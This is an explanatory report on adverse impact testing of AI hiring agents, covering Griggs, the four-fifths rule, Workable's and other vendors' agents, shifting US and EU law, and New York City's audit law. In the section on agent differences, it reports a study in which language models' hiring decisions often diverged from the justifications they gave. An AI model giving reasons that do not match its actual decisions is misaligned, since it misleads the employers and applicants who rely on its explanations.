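# Adverse impact testing of general-purpose AI agents that make hiring decisions

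## What adverse impact testing is, and how a hiring agent differs from a scoring model

Adverse impact testing compares how often a hiring procedure passes applicants from different race, sex or age groups, to see whether one group passes at a substantially lower rate than another. It doesn't require proof that the employer intended to discriminate. US employers have long tested exams and other traditional procedures this way, and later began testing scoring software too. Some now delegate the early stages of hiring to general-purpose AI agents, which work quite differently from scoring software.

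### Griggs v. Duke Power

The idea goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly confined Black employees to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. Since 1955 it had also required a high school diploma from anyone starting outside Labor. When it dropped the racial restriction, it extended the diploma rule to transfers out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on employment discrimination (Title VII) took effect, it added two commercial aptitude tests for new employees in every department except Labor. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would fail.

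Both rules applied to everyone, Black or white. The Court of Appeals found no discriminatory purpose behind them and let them stand. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives, so a lack of bad intent did not justify requirements that acted as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and had no connection to ability on the job. The justices acknowledged signs of good faith, since Duke paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. But Duke had never seriously studied whether a diploma or a test score predicted performance, and employees without diplomas had continued to do satisfactory work and earn promotions. The Court added that Title VII guarantees nobody a job and that employers may keep using tests that reasonably measure job performance.

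The statistics in *Griggs*, which appear in a footnote, don't describe Duke's own applicants. The 1960 census showed that 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had completed high school. For the aptitude tests, the Court cited a different case, in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of whites and 6% of Blacks passed a set of tests including the two that Duke used. Borrowing these figures was reasonable because a diploma rule is much the same everywhere and a printed exam has the same questions wherever it is given.

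### The legal claim and the arithmetic

The claim that succeeded in *Griggs* is known as disparate impact. It differs from disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. An employer who rejects a woman because she is a woman commits disparate treatment, even if women as a group do well in that employer's hiring. Duke's diploma rule had a disparate impact because it applied equally to each person but produced very different results for the two groups. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a technical assistance document on hiring algorithms, applies the disparate impact framework to software and does not cover intentional discrimination.

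A disparate impact claim under Title VII has three steps.

1. The person suing shows that a particular selection procedure has a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer can then defend the procedure by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer manages that, the person suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another available procedure that would serve the employer's purpose as well with less adverse impact.

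Adverse impact testing supplies evidence for step one only. If a test shows adverse impact, the employer may still successfully defend the procedure in the later steps.

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 men and 40 women reach the interview, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.40, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact, so this result would count. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978 and whose standing is now in dispute. The figures in the *Griggs* footnote give impact ratios of about 0.35 for the diploma requirement and 0.10 for the tests.

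The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women get through, the ratio is 0.67, which is below 0.80, but the difference could easily be luck. This is why courts often look at statistical significance too. The EEOC also warned that it might not accept a ratio of 0.80 or higher as enough to show that a procedure is lawful.

### How a fixed scoring model decides

A fixed scoring model is software that applies the same learned formula to every applicant for a job until somebody retrains it. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of one. HireVue sells recorded video interviews that software scores. A transcription system first turns the candidate's speech into text. A language model, trained further on interview data, then converts the text into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. Finally a regression formula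 turns those numbers into a score for one competency, such as adaptability or communication. There are 19 competencies, each with its own model. HireVue fitted the formulas to the judgments of trained human raters, and across 99,411 rated responses the software's scores correlate with the raters' at 0.69 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. (That is agreement with raters, which is a different thing from predicting who will do the job well.)

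A scoring model gives each set of answers x a score f(x), and the employer sets a pass mark c. A group's selection rate is the probability that an applicant from that group scores at least c. A tester can estimate this probability by running a few thousand applicants through the model. Because f and c are fixed, the estimate from one test also applies to later applicants, as long as they resemble the people in the test.

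HireVue tests each competency model for adverse impact before the model scores any real candidate, and updates its models about once a year. According to HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, the company does not change a model that affects candidates' scores without consulting the customer. An employer can therefore know, at least roughly, how long a test result will apply.

"Fixed" needs some qualification, because employers choose which competencies to measure, how to weight them and where to put the pass mark. The same model can satisfy the four-fifths rule at one pass mark and fail it at another. HireVue also overstates the rule's status by calling it "mandated" by the EEOC. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, Raghavan and Kim (2026) accept that some other tests of this type are more statistically robust, but argue that all of them miss things when applied retrospectively, and that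 using them as targets while building a model adds further problems, including the chance to game them. These weaknesses apply even to scoring models, which at least stay the same during testing.

### How a hiring agent fills a vacancy

A hiring agent is a general-purpose language model, with instructions and tools, that carries out hiring steps such as searching, screening, messaging and ranking. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, use a slightly narrower definition, in which a recruiting agent tracks the state of a case, observes its environment through tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. They call an agent "action-capable" if it can also change outside systems or send consequential messages.

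Workable, a maker of applicant tracking software, documents a deployed product that fits this description. Suppose a manager wants a salesperson.

The manager first chats with the agent, which asks about the team, the skills and any legal requirements, and suggests details from similar roles and from the company's past data in the system. Workable advises against pasting in a finished job description. The conversation produces an "ideal candidate profile", a list of criteria in up to 14 categories such as work experience, language proficiency and availability. The agent marks some criteria as must-haves based on how it interprets the conversation. The manager can change those marks, add criteria, or turn a criterion into a disqualifier. The agent then writes the job advertisement and the application questions.

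Next, the agent looks for people who have not applied. In *Meet Workable Agent*, the company's product announcement, Cronyn says the pool contains more than 400 million profiles. The agent takes the top search results, removes anyone who clearly fails a disqualifying criterion, and keeps searching until it reaches its target. It emails the remaining people to invite them to a chat, where it confirms their interest and asks about anything unclear in their profiles. It can ask similar questions of applicants whose applications have gaps.

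The agent rates each criterion as met, partially met, not met, disqualifying or unknown. A must-have is worth two points and a nice-to-have is worth one. A partial match earns half the points, and the software converts the total to a 100-point scale. Recruiters see candidates sorted from highest score to lowest. If the employer has turned on the relevant settings, the agent can, without human involvement, move candidates above a chosen score to the next stage and reject those who fail a disqualifier. A recruiter can reverse a rejection, and the agent stops acting on a candidate after any manual activity on their file. Workable leaves the employer responsible for complying with discrimination law.

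Other vendors have built similar agents. Oracle's *Redwood Experience* documentation describes an agent that reads a job requisition, rewrites it as a plain-language search and passes the search to a second agent for matching. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant became available to all customers in September 2025, according to the trade newsletter ERE.

### Four differences that matter for testing

An agent takes its criteria from context. HireVue's customers pick from a menu of competencies, each already tested, but Workable's criteria come out of a conversation, so two managers hiring for the same job can end up with different lists. LinkedIn's product lets a recruiter point to a "perfect" candidate and infers which skills to look for, and it adapts to each recruiter's preferences over time. Criteria can also change while a vacancy is open, and Workable gives two accounts of what happens then.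 In one, the software rescores every candidate when a must-have changes. In the other, candidates it has already evaluated keep their old scores until a recruiter asks for a new evaluation. Applicants for one job would then be ranked together on scores from different criteria, and an impact ratio computed over that vacancy would mix two procedures.

Workable supplies written reasoning for each match, but this reasoning may not reliably show which criteria the agent applied. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) ran four language models on 210 resumes for 14 job roles and found that the models' decisions often diverged from the justifications they gave.

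A language model can also produce different outputs from the same input, because in most settings it generates text by sampling from probabilities. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* warns customers that language models "can produce variable results". PageUp sells a hybrid in which a language model picks out the skills in a job description and a resume, and a fixed formula then computes the match. The formula always gives the same result for the same skills, but the result can change if the model picks out different skills on a second run.

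Under Workable's point system, a change in one judgment can determine whether a candidate advances. For example, a job with four must-haves and two nice-to-haves has a maximum of 10 points. A candidate who meets three must-haves, partially meets the fourth and meets one nice-to-have gets 8 points, or a score of 80. If the model reads the same resume again and marks the fourth must-have as not met, the score falls to 70. With automatic advancement set at 75, the candidate advances only on the first reading.

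Irrelevant changes in presentation can also affect a model's choice. When Roy and colleagues asked models to choose between two resumes, the order of the resumes significantly altered which one they picked, but the experiment found little or no bias linked to names. An agent can therefore be inconsistent without being harder on any group. A tester still needs to know the noise floor, which is how much the outputs differ when the same input is run again, before interpreting a gap between groups.

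A hiring agent can also influence a hiring decision at many steps. HireVue's model produces a score at one identifiable point, where an employer can count who passed. Workable's agent affects the outcome when it drafts the criteria, searches for candidates, writes emails, asks follow-up questions, scores and rejects. Small gaps can compound along the way. If women have an impact ratio of 0.90 at each of three successive stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole sequence is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.73, which fails. Zhao and Wei, who reviewed 40 works on AI recruitment, make the general point that scores for the final output conceal failures earlier in the pipeline.

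Search is probably the hardest stage to examine, because people the agent never finds are not counted as applicants. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026) describes one hiring request for which a strong general web agent returned five people, the paper's own agent found 46, and nobody appeared on both lists. This suggests that the choice of agent can determine who gets considered, but it is a single request, reported by researchers presenting their own system, and it gives no information about the race or sex of the people on either list.

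The last difference is that the underlying model gets replaced, often by a company other than the product's vendor. PageUp's matching runs on Anthropic models through Amazon's cloud service. HireVue, which uses outside language models for several features other than its scored interviews, lists the end of support for a third-party model version among its reasons for updating a product. A new model may apply a criterion such as "experience in a startup environment" more strictly, so different people could pass even if the criterion's wording and the employer's settings stay the same.

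Because of these differences, a test result describes one configuration of the agent, meaning its model version, instructions, job description, tools and settings. Roy and colleagues likewise treat readiness for use as a property of the configured system, not of the language model alone. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court could apply pass rates from another case to Duke Power because the exams were the same. With a hiring agent, it is unclear whether a result carries over even from one vacancy to the next at the same company. This raises the question of whether a test designed for exams and fixed scoring models can tell us anything reliable about a hiring agent.

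## Which laws call for the test in the United States and Europe

No US federal statute requires private employers to run an adverse impact test. Title VII makes an employer liable for unjustified adverse impact even if it never tested for it, so employers test mainly to find a problem before a plaintiff's expert does. Federal agencies built guidance and enforcement programs based on Title VII, but they have been dismantling both since April 2025. The statute has not changed, and several states have strengthened their own rules.

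### Title VII and who can enforce it

Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII in 1991. Until then the doctrine rested on *Griggs* and later rulings. In 1989 the Supreme Court made these claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, which held that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification. The workers then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress reversed that part of the ruling, so the employer must now prove the justification. Congress kept the *Wards Cove* requirement that the plaintiff identify the particular practice that caused the disparity.

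Both the EEOC and rejected applicants can enforce these provisions. An applicant first files a charge with the EEOC, and can sue once the agency issues a right-to-sue notice. If the EEOC decides not to pursue disparate impact, the applicant can therefore still sue, but without the agency's investigation.

Losing the EEOC as an investigator matters a good deal when software makes the decisions, because a rejected applicant doesn't know how many men and women applied, which criteria the agent used or how it scored anyone else. The EEOC can demand these records during an investigation, but a private plaintiff usually has to get past a motion to dismiss before she sees them.

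### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, whose stated goal is to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot amend a statute, so this order's effect depended on what the agencies did next.

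The EEOC complied quickly. *EEOC Doubles Down on Targeting of Disparate Impact Liability* (Konkel, 2025) reports that Andrea Lucas, then the agency's acting chair, publicly committed it to the order in May 2025. The agency then dropped its pending disparate impact cases and cut funding for similar claims at state agencies, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a briefing by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. An enforcement plan of June 4, 2026 gave priority to disparate treatment. Under that plan, the EEOC no longer investigates disparate impact claims, according to Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional*.

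Other withdrawals followed over the summer and autumn. On July 21, 2026, the commissioners voted 2-1 to propose ending the EEO-1 report (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have used this form to tell the agency how many workers of each sex, race and ethnicity they employ in ten broad job categories. Because the form doesn't cover applicants, it can't be used to compute selection rates, but it can help investigators decide which employers to examine. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Commissioner Kotagal defended the collection at the vote partly because disparate impact analyses use such data.

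In October the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) describes that guidance as a set of best practices for employers. An employer could easily give an agent the kind of rule the guidance covered, such as disqualifying applicants who have criminal records.

### The Justice Department opinion of June 2026

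In February 2026 Lucas, by then the EEOC's chair, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC had interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions, answered on June 9 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office concluded that the EEOC's interpretations are unconstitutional, but that courts can save the statute by reading it more narrowly.

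The constitutional argument starts from the principle that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure private parties to do so. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. If an unequal result alone can lead to liability, an employer's safest course is to track results by race and adjust them, which is itself racial discrimination. The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The lawyers conclude that disparate impact can survive only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. They borrow this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent Supreme Court decision that narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

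According to the opinion, testing itself is part of the problem, because the Uniform Guidelines bring race into the evaluation of almost every employment practice. An employer often can't know whether a procedure has an adverse impact until it tests for one.

The Office of Legal Counsel then sets out three corrections, and treats all of them as necessary.

The first makes business necessity easier to prove. An employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful for serving a valid business purpose". Selection procedures are presumed to be job related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.

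The second requires a plaintiff to allege at the outset, and later prove, that the specific practice she challenges caused the disparity, not outside factors or the employer's other practices.

Third, a plaintiff must prove that another available practice would have less disparate impact and would serve the employer just as well, taking into account cost and other burdens. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the plaintiff loses. The reasoning is that refusing an alternative suggests a hidden motive only if the alternative has no downside, since an employer might refuse a more expensive one simply to save money.

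The opinion does not cover age claims, because age does not get the same constitutional protection as race. The best-known lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, includes such claims. Under the opinion, statistics can still help to prove intentional discrimination. The opinion also states that disparate impact law protects majority groups as much as minorities, so on any reading a tester should compute impact ratios for white and male applicants too.

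### The reply, and which reading a court would apply

On July 1, 2026, a group calling itself the EEO Leaders, which includes the former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. The law firm Husch Blackwell's alert *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes it. The group argues that since 1964 the text of Title VII has barred practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, whatever the employer's motive, and that a presumption of job-relatedness contradicts the statute. It also objects that the constitutional argument relies on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and that *Callais* concerned legislators drawing electoral districts by race, not a company's hiring test. Finally, it says the Justice Department offers no evidence that the established reading pushes employers into race-based decisions.

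The former officials seem to have the stronger argument about existing law. The opinion's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high school graduation, the two requirements the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Justice Department's lawyers respond that Duke Power's record of segregation created a serious risk of intentional discrimination, even though the lower courts found none. That is a fair description of Duke Power, but the Supreme Court accepted the finding of no discriminatory intent and still ruled against the company. A presumption in the employer's favor is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 amendments, which put the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer.

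The constitutional question is more open. The *Ricci* majority expressly declined to decide it, and *Callais* suggests that the present Court might be receptive to a challenge. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) saw the Justice Department's opinion as groundwork for asking the justices to revisit *Griggs*.

For now the opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, as Epstein Becker Green point out. Courts will still decide applicants' lawsuits under the 1991 text and existing precedents. Some employers appear to be becoming less cautious anyway. Labor economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had come to them for broad statistical audits in recent years, though this is the impression of a few consultants who sell those audits. One compliance lawyer saw reason for caution because much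 of what employers do now is unlikely to reach court before the current president leaves office.

### What each reading would mean for a hiring agent

If an agent screening applications for a sales job advances 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.67. A rejected woman who sues can show the gap, but not whether it came from the criteria the agent drafted, how it read the resumes or the cutoff score it used.

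Title VII normally requires a plaintiff to tie the disparity to a particular practice. But under the established reading, if she proves that the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. An agent that writes criteria and applies them inside a single language model looks like a good candidate for this exception, though it won't always qualify. Workable's agent, for example, rates each criterion separately, so an employer that kept those ratings could argue that the elements can be separated.

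Once the plaintiff has shown adverse impact, the employer has to prove that the agent's screening was job related for the sales position. This will be difficult if nobody at the company knows what the agent screened for, or if the criteria changed while the position was open.

When an agent's reasons are hard to isolate, the Justice Department's reading would shift most of the risk from the employer, who bears it under the established reading, to the applicant. The applicant would have to name the specific practice and allege facts showing that it caused the gap, before seeing any of the employer's records. The opinion does not discuss the exception for inseparable processes. The employer could then answer that an agent is a rational way to sort 2,000 applications, which is hard to deny.

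The requirement of a proven alternative calls for evidence of lower impact, which is easier to get for an agent than for a printed exam. An alternative exam has to be developed, but anyone with access to an agent can delete a criterion, run the same 2,000 applications again and compare the results in an afternoon. Evidence that the alternative selects equally good salespeople is much harder to get, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. A court that followed the Justice Department would probably find the alternative's effectiveness debatable, and the claim would fail.

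If disparate impact law exists only to expose hidden motives, it's also unclear whose motive counts when a manager described a job in good faith and another company's model turned the description into criteria. The clearest case of intent would be an employer who saw a bad test result, had an equally good configuration available and refused to switch. The former EEOC leaders object more broadly that the opinion would let employers use AI screening without ever checking it against the job's requirements. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, they call disparate impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated decisions.

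### The Uniform Guidelines

The Uniform Guidelines are the closest thing to a federal instruction to test. They call for employers with more than 100 employees to check each job for adverse impact at least once a year, for every race, sex and ethnic group that makes up at least 2% of the relevant workforce. They treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which means having evidence that the procedure measures or predicts job performance.

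The Office of Legal Counsel calls this validation scheme both unlawful and unworkable. Its lawyers counted 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of validation study. In their view, an employer who fully complies has done far more than Title VII requires.

The EEOC is withdrawing the Guidelines in two parts, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). One rule would rescind the interpretive part, including the validation standards. The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. By October the rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The final rule does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026, so the Guidelines formally remain in place. A separate proposal, which still has to go through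 public comment, would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity.

The recordkeeping proposal may matter more for testing. To compute an impact ratio, an employer must know who applied and which groups they belong to, whereas federal advice only helps interpret the result.

Four agencies adopted the Guidelines, and the EEOC's withdrawal would not by its own terms affect how the others apply them. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which succeeded one of the four, the Civil Service Commission, as the federal government's personnel agency, has already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, citing the Justice Department's opinion. OPM kept the requirement that federal hiring procedures be job related and based on sound job analysis. The removal took effect on July 31, and NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal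 Hiring Regulations* predicts that it will have little practical effect on private employers.

Courts have long accepted validation under the Guidelines as a way to prove business necessity. The National Law Review describes this as a safe harbor that employers would lose if the Guidelines were rescinded, though they could still be held liable. Judges may keep using the same principles because they reflect decades of testing science and Supreme Court precedent. Vendors of fixed scoring models who have already done studies to the 1978 standards have the most to lose from this uncertainty. Employers using agents rarely have a stable procedure to which such a study could apply, so the uncertainty affects them less.

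### State laws

State law is now the firmer reason to test in much of the country, because it applies regardless of what the EEOC decides to enforce. SHRM, the human resources association, reported in August 2026 that New York and New Jersey had recently expanded disparate impact liability and that Illinois and Maryland had passed legislation to codify it. California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota also recognize it through statute or case law.

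Some states also address AI by name, and their definitions are broad enough to cover a hiring agent. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to cover any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions, and the amendment expressly includes generative AI. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply to a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making regarding an employment benefit". January 2025 guidance from New Jersey's civil rights division describes a tool "used to automate all or part of the human decision-making process".

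None of these definitions requires a score or a fixed formula, and none exempts a system because a recruiter makes the final choice. Coverage is less certain for an agent that only drafts criteria or only searches for candidates. California's phrase "facilitates human decision making" probably covers such an agent. The Illinois definition clearly covers the technology, so any dispute there would be about whether the employer used it in recruitment or hiring. Searching for candidates is recruitment under any ordinary meaning of the word.

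All three states prohibit discriminatory effects, whatever the employer intended. Illinois also requires employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring decisions, and it bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. An agent that favors candidates who live near the office could violate the zip code ban even if no one instructed it to favor them.

California requires employers to keep automated-decision data for four years. It does not require them to test for bias, but in a discrimination case, anti-bias testing can count in the employer's favor, and a lack of testing is also relevant. A court can consider the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them. Tests of agents tend to be weak on recency and scope. If an employer tested one configuration in January and has since changed the model and the instructions, the test would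 not be very persuasive evidence.

Colorado's 2024 AI act went further than any of these. It covered any system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", and it required companies using such systems to assess them every year for the risk of discrimination. In 2025 legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026 to allow time for revisions, so the 2024 text may not match what Colorado requires now. New York City's law is narrower, but it requires an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios.

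An employer that buys an AI agent from a vendor still carries legal risk. Cara Crotty, an employment lawyer whom SHRM interviewed, expects plaintiffs to sue the employer that used the tool. California's regulations can also apply to vendors, because they treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's legal agent.

### The European Union

EU equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which closely resembles disparate impact. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify the rule as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. As in the United States, the prohibition gives employers a reason to test but does not require them to.

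The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties specific to AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems meant for recruitment or selection, in particular to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Workable's agent would fit that description. Companies that supply such systems must examine their training data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers that use them must monitor how they work, keep the logs and tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used. The Act sets no four-fifths rule and does not require anyone to publish selection rates.

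Under a provision that matters especially for general-purpose agents, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties as well as the user's. An employer that gives an ordinary AI office assistant instructions for ranking resumes may therefore have become the supplier of a high-risk hiring system.

The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so employers in Europe should check which date is in force before making plans.

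## New York City's audit law: what it measures, whether it covers agents, how it has been enforced

New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes a bias audit, down to the formula, but attaches no penalty to a bad result. Most discrimination laws instead prohibit certain results and leave employers to work out how to check for them. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

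### What the employer has to do

Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), an employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law applies to jobs based at a New York office at least part of the time, to fully remote jobs attached to a New York office, and to employment agencies located in the city.

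The employer is responsible for making sure the tool has been audited. A vendor may hire an auditor for its own product and share the results with customers, but the employer pays the penalty if nobody has audited the tool. The auditor can't have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, can't work for the employer or the vendor, and can't have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

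Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection or scoring rate, and impact ratio for each group. It also gives the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. The employer must add the date it began using the tool and keep all of this online for six months after it last uses the tool.

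Employers must tell applicants who live in the city, at least 10 business days in advance, that they will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The second requirement is harder to meet when an agent works out its criteria in conversation with a manager, or when the criteria change while the vacancy is open. This is less of a problem in practice because a notice on the employer's website doesn't have to be specific to a position. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, although the city's rule doesn't require the employer to provide one.

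The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give notice. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is 365 days at $1,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost an employer far more. Applicants can't sue under Local Law 144 itself, but it doesn't affect their rights under other laws.

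### The calculation for a tool that selects

In April 2023, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted a rule that specifies the audit's calculations (*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, 2023). If a tool selects candidates to move forward or sorts them into classes, the auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. The combinations matter because a tool could treat women and Black applicants acceptably overall and still treat Black women badly.

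The rule includes a worked example, in which a vendor supplies records from several employers. These are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Female | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
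| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Only the last row, which covers 17 women, has a ratio below 0.80. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. Even if these women had the same chance of selection as everyone else in the example, seven or fewer would be selected by chance about 39% of the time.

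The rule partly addresses this by letting an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and 17 of 2,571 is 0.7%. The summary must still give the category's number of applicants and selection rate, along with the auditor's reason for the exclusion, so a reader can still compute the ratio. However, the audits tend to omit impact ratios for the smallest groups. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had omitted 20% of the impact ratios on this ground, mostly for Indigenous groups.

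(The city's example also contains a slip. Its race table shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, for a ratio of 0.97. The rows for Hispanic men and Hispanic women add up to 172 of 395, which would make the ratio 0.84.)

### The calculation for a tool that scores

Some tools only produce a score and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these tools, the auditor computes each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

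The rule illustrates this with a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 92 men, 54.3% scored above the median, compared with 44.7% of 76 women, so the ratio for women is 0.82. The gap is much wider when sex is combined with race or ethnicity. Of the 12 Asian women, 25% scored above the median, compared with 75% of the 16 Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33.

The audit compares how often each group scores above the median, but few employers advance half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 18 men and 2 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11. In a comment posted with the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the audit firm Holistic AI warned of a related weakness,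 that the metric could be misleading when scores cluster around two peaks, but the department kept the median.

A smaller problem is that an agent that scores applicants on half a dozen criteria, as Workable's does, will give many of them identical scores. If 40 of 100 applicants score exactly 80 and the median is 80, the calculation counts all 40 as not above the median, even if the employer advances everyone over 75. An agent that scores applicants and then advances those over a cutoff is both a scoring tool and a selection tool, so under the wording of the rule an auditor should run both calculations, though the selection rates will usually be more informative.

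### Which data the auditor may use

Under the rule, an employer must rely on an audit that used "historical data", meaning records of the tool's actual use on applicants, unless there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The employer may then rely on an audit that used other data, which the rule calls "test data". The department has not defined "statistically significant" and leaves it to the auditor. Its only requirement for test data is that the summary must explain where the data came from and why the auditor used them.

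Some auditors have used this freedom poorly. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. About 16% of the reports used test data. In two cases, the test data gave no information about the tool. In one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in the other, the test data produced equal selection rates for every group.

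Historical data have gaps too, because many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors from inferring it. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants. They calculated how much the missing data could change each impact ratio. If a group had *s* selected among *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In the city's example of selection rates, 250 applicants are unknown. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 of 640, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate of any racial group.

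With bounds like these, 70% of the published impact ratios could lie below 0.80, though Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case. If unknown applicants resemble the known ones, the figure is 28%.

### What the audit leaves out

The law requires audits to cover only sex, race and ethnicity. An agent that rejected every applicant over 50, or everyone whose resume mentioned a disability, could still get a clean audit. Auditors may test more categories, but nearly all of those in Gerchick and colleagues' sample tested only the required ones.

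The rule takes its categories from the EEO-1 report, a federal form that the EEOC has proposed to end. If the EEOC does so, the city will probably have to redefine the categories.

The audit does not cover validation. In the "culture fit" example, the auditor compares groups' scores but does not check whether culture fit predicts job performance or what the tool measures under that name.

The rule also does not require a significance test for any individual ratio. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. Each ratio divides a group's rate by the highest rate. When some groups have only a dozen members, the highest rate is often high by chance, which lowers the other ratios. Even a tool that treats all groups equally would quite often produce a ratio below 0.80 somewhere in the table.

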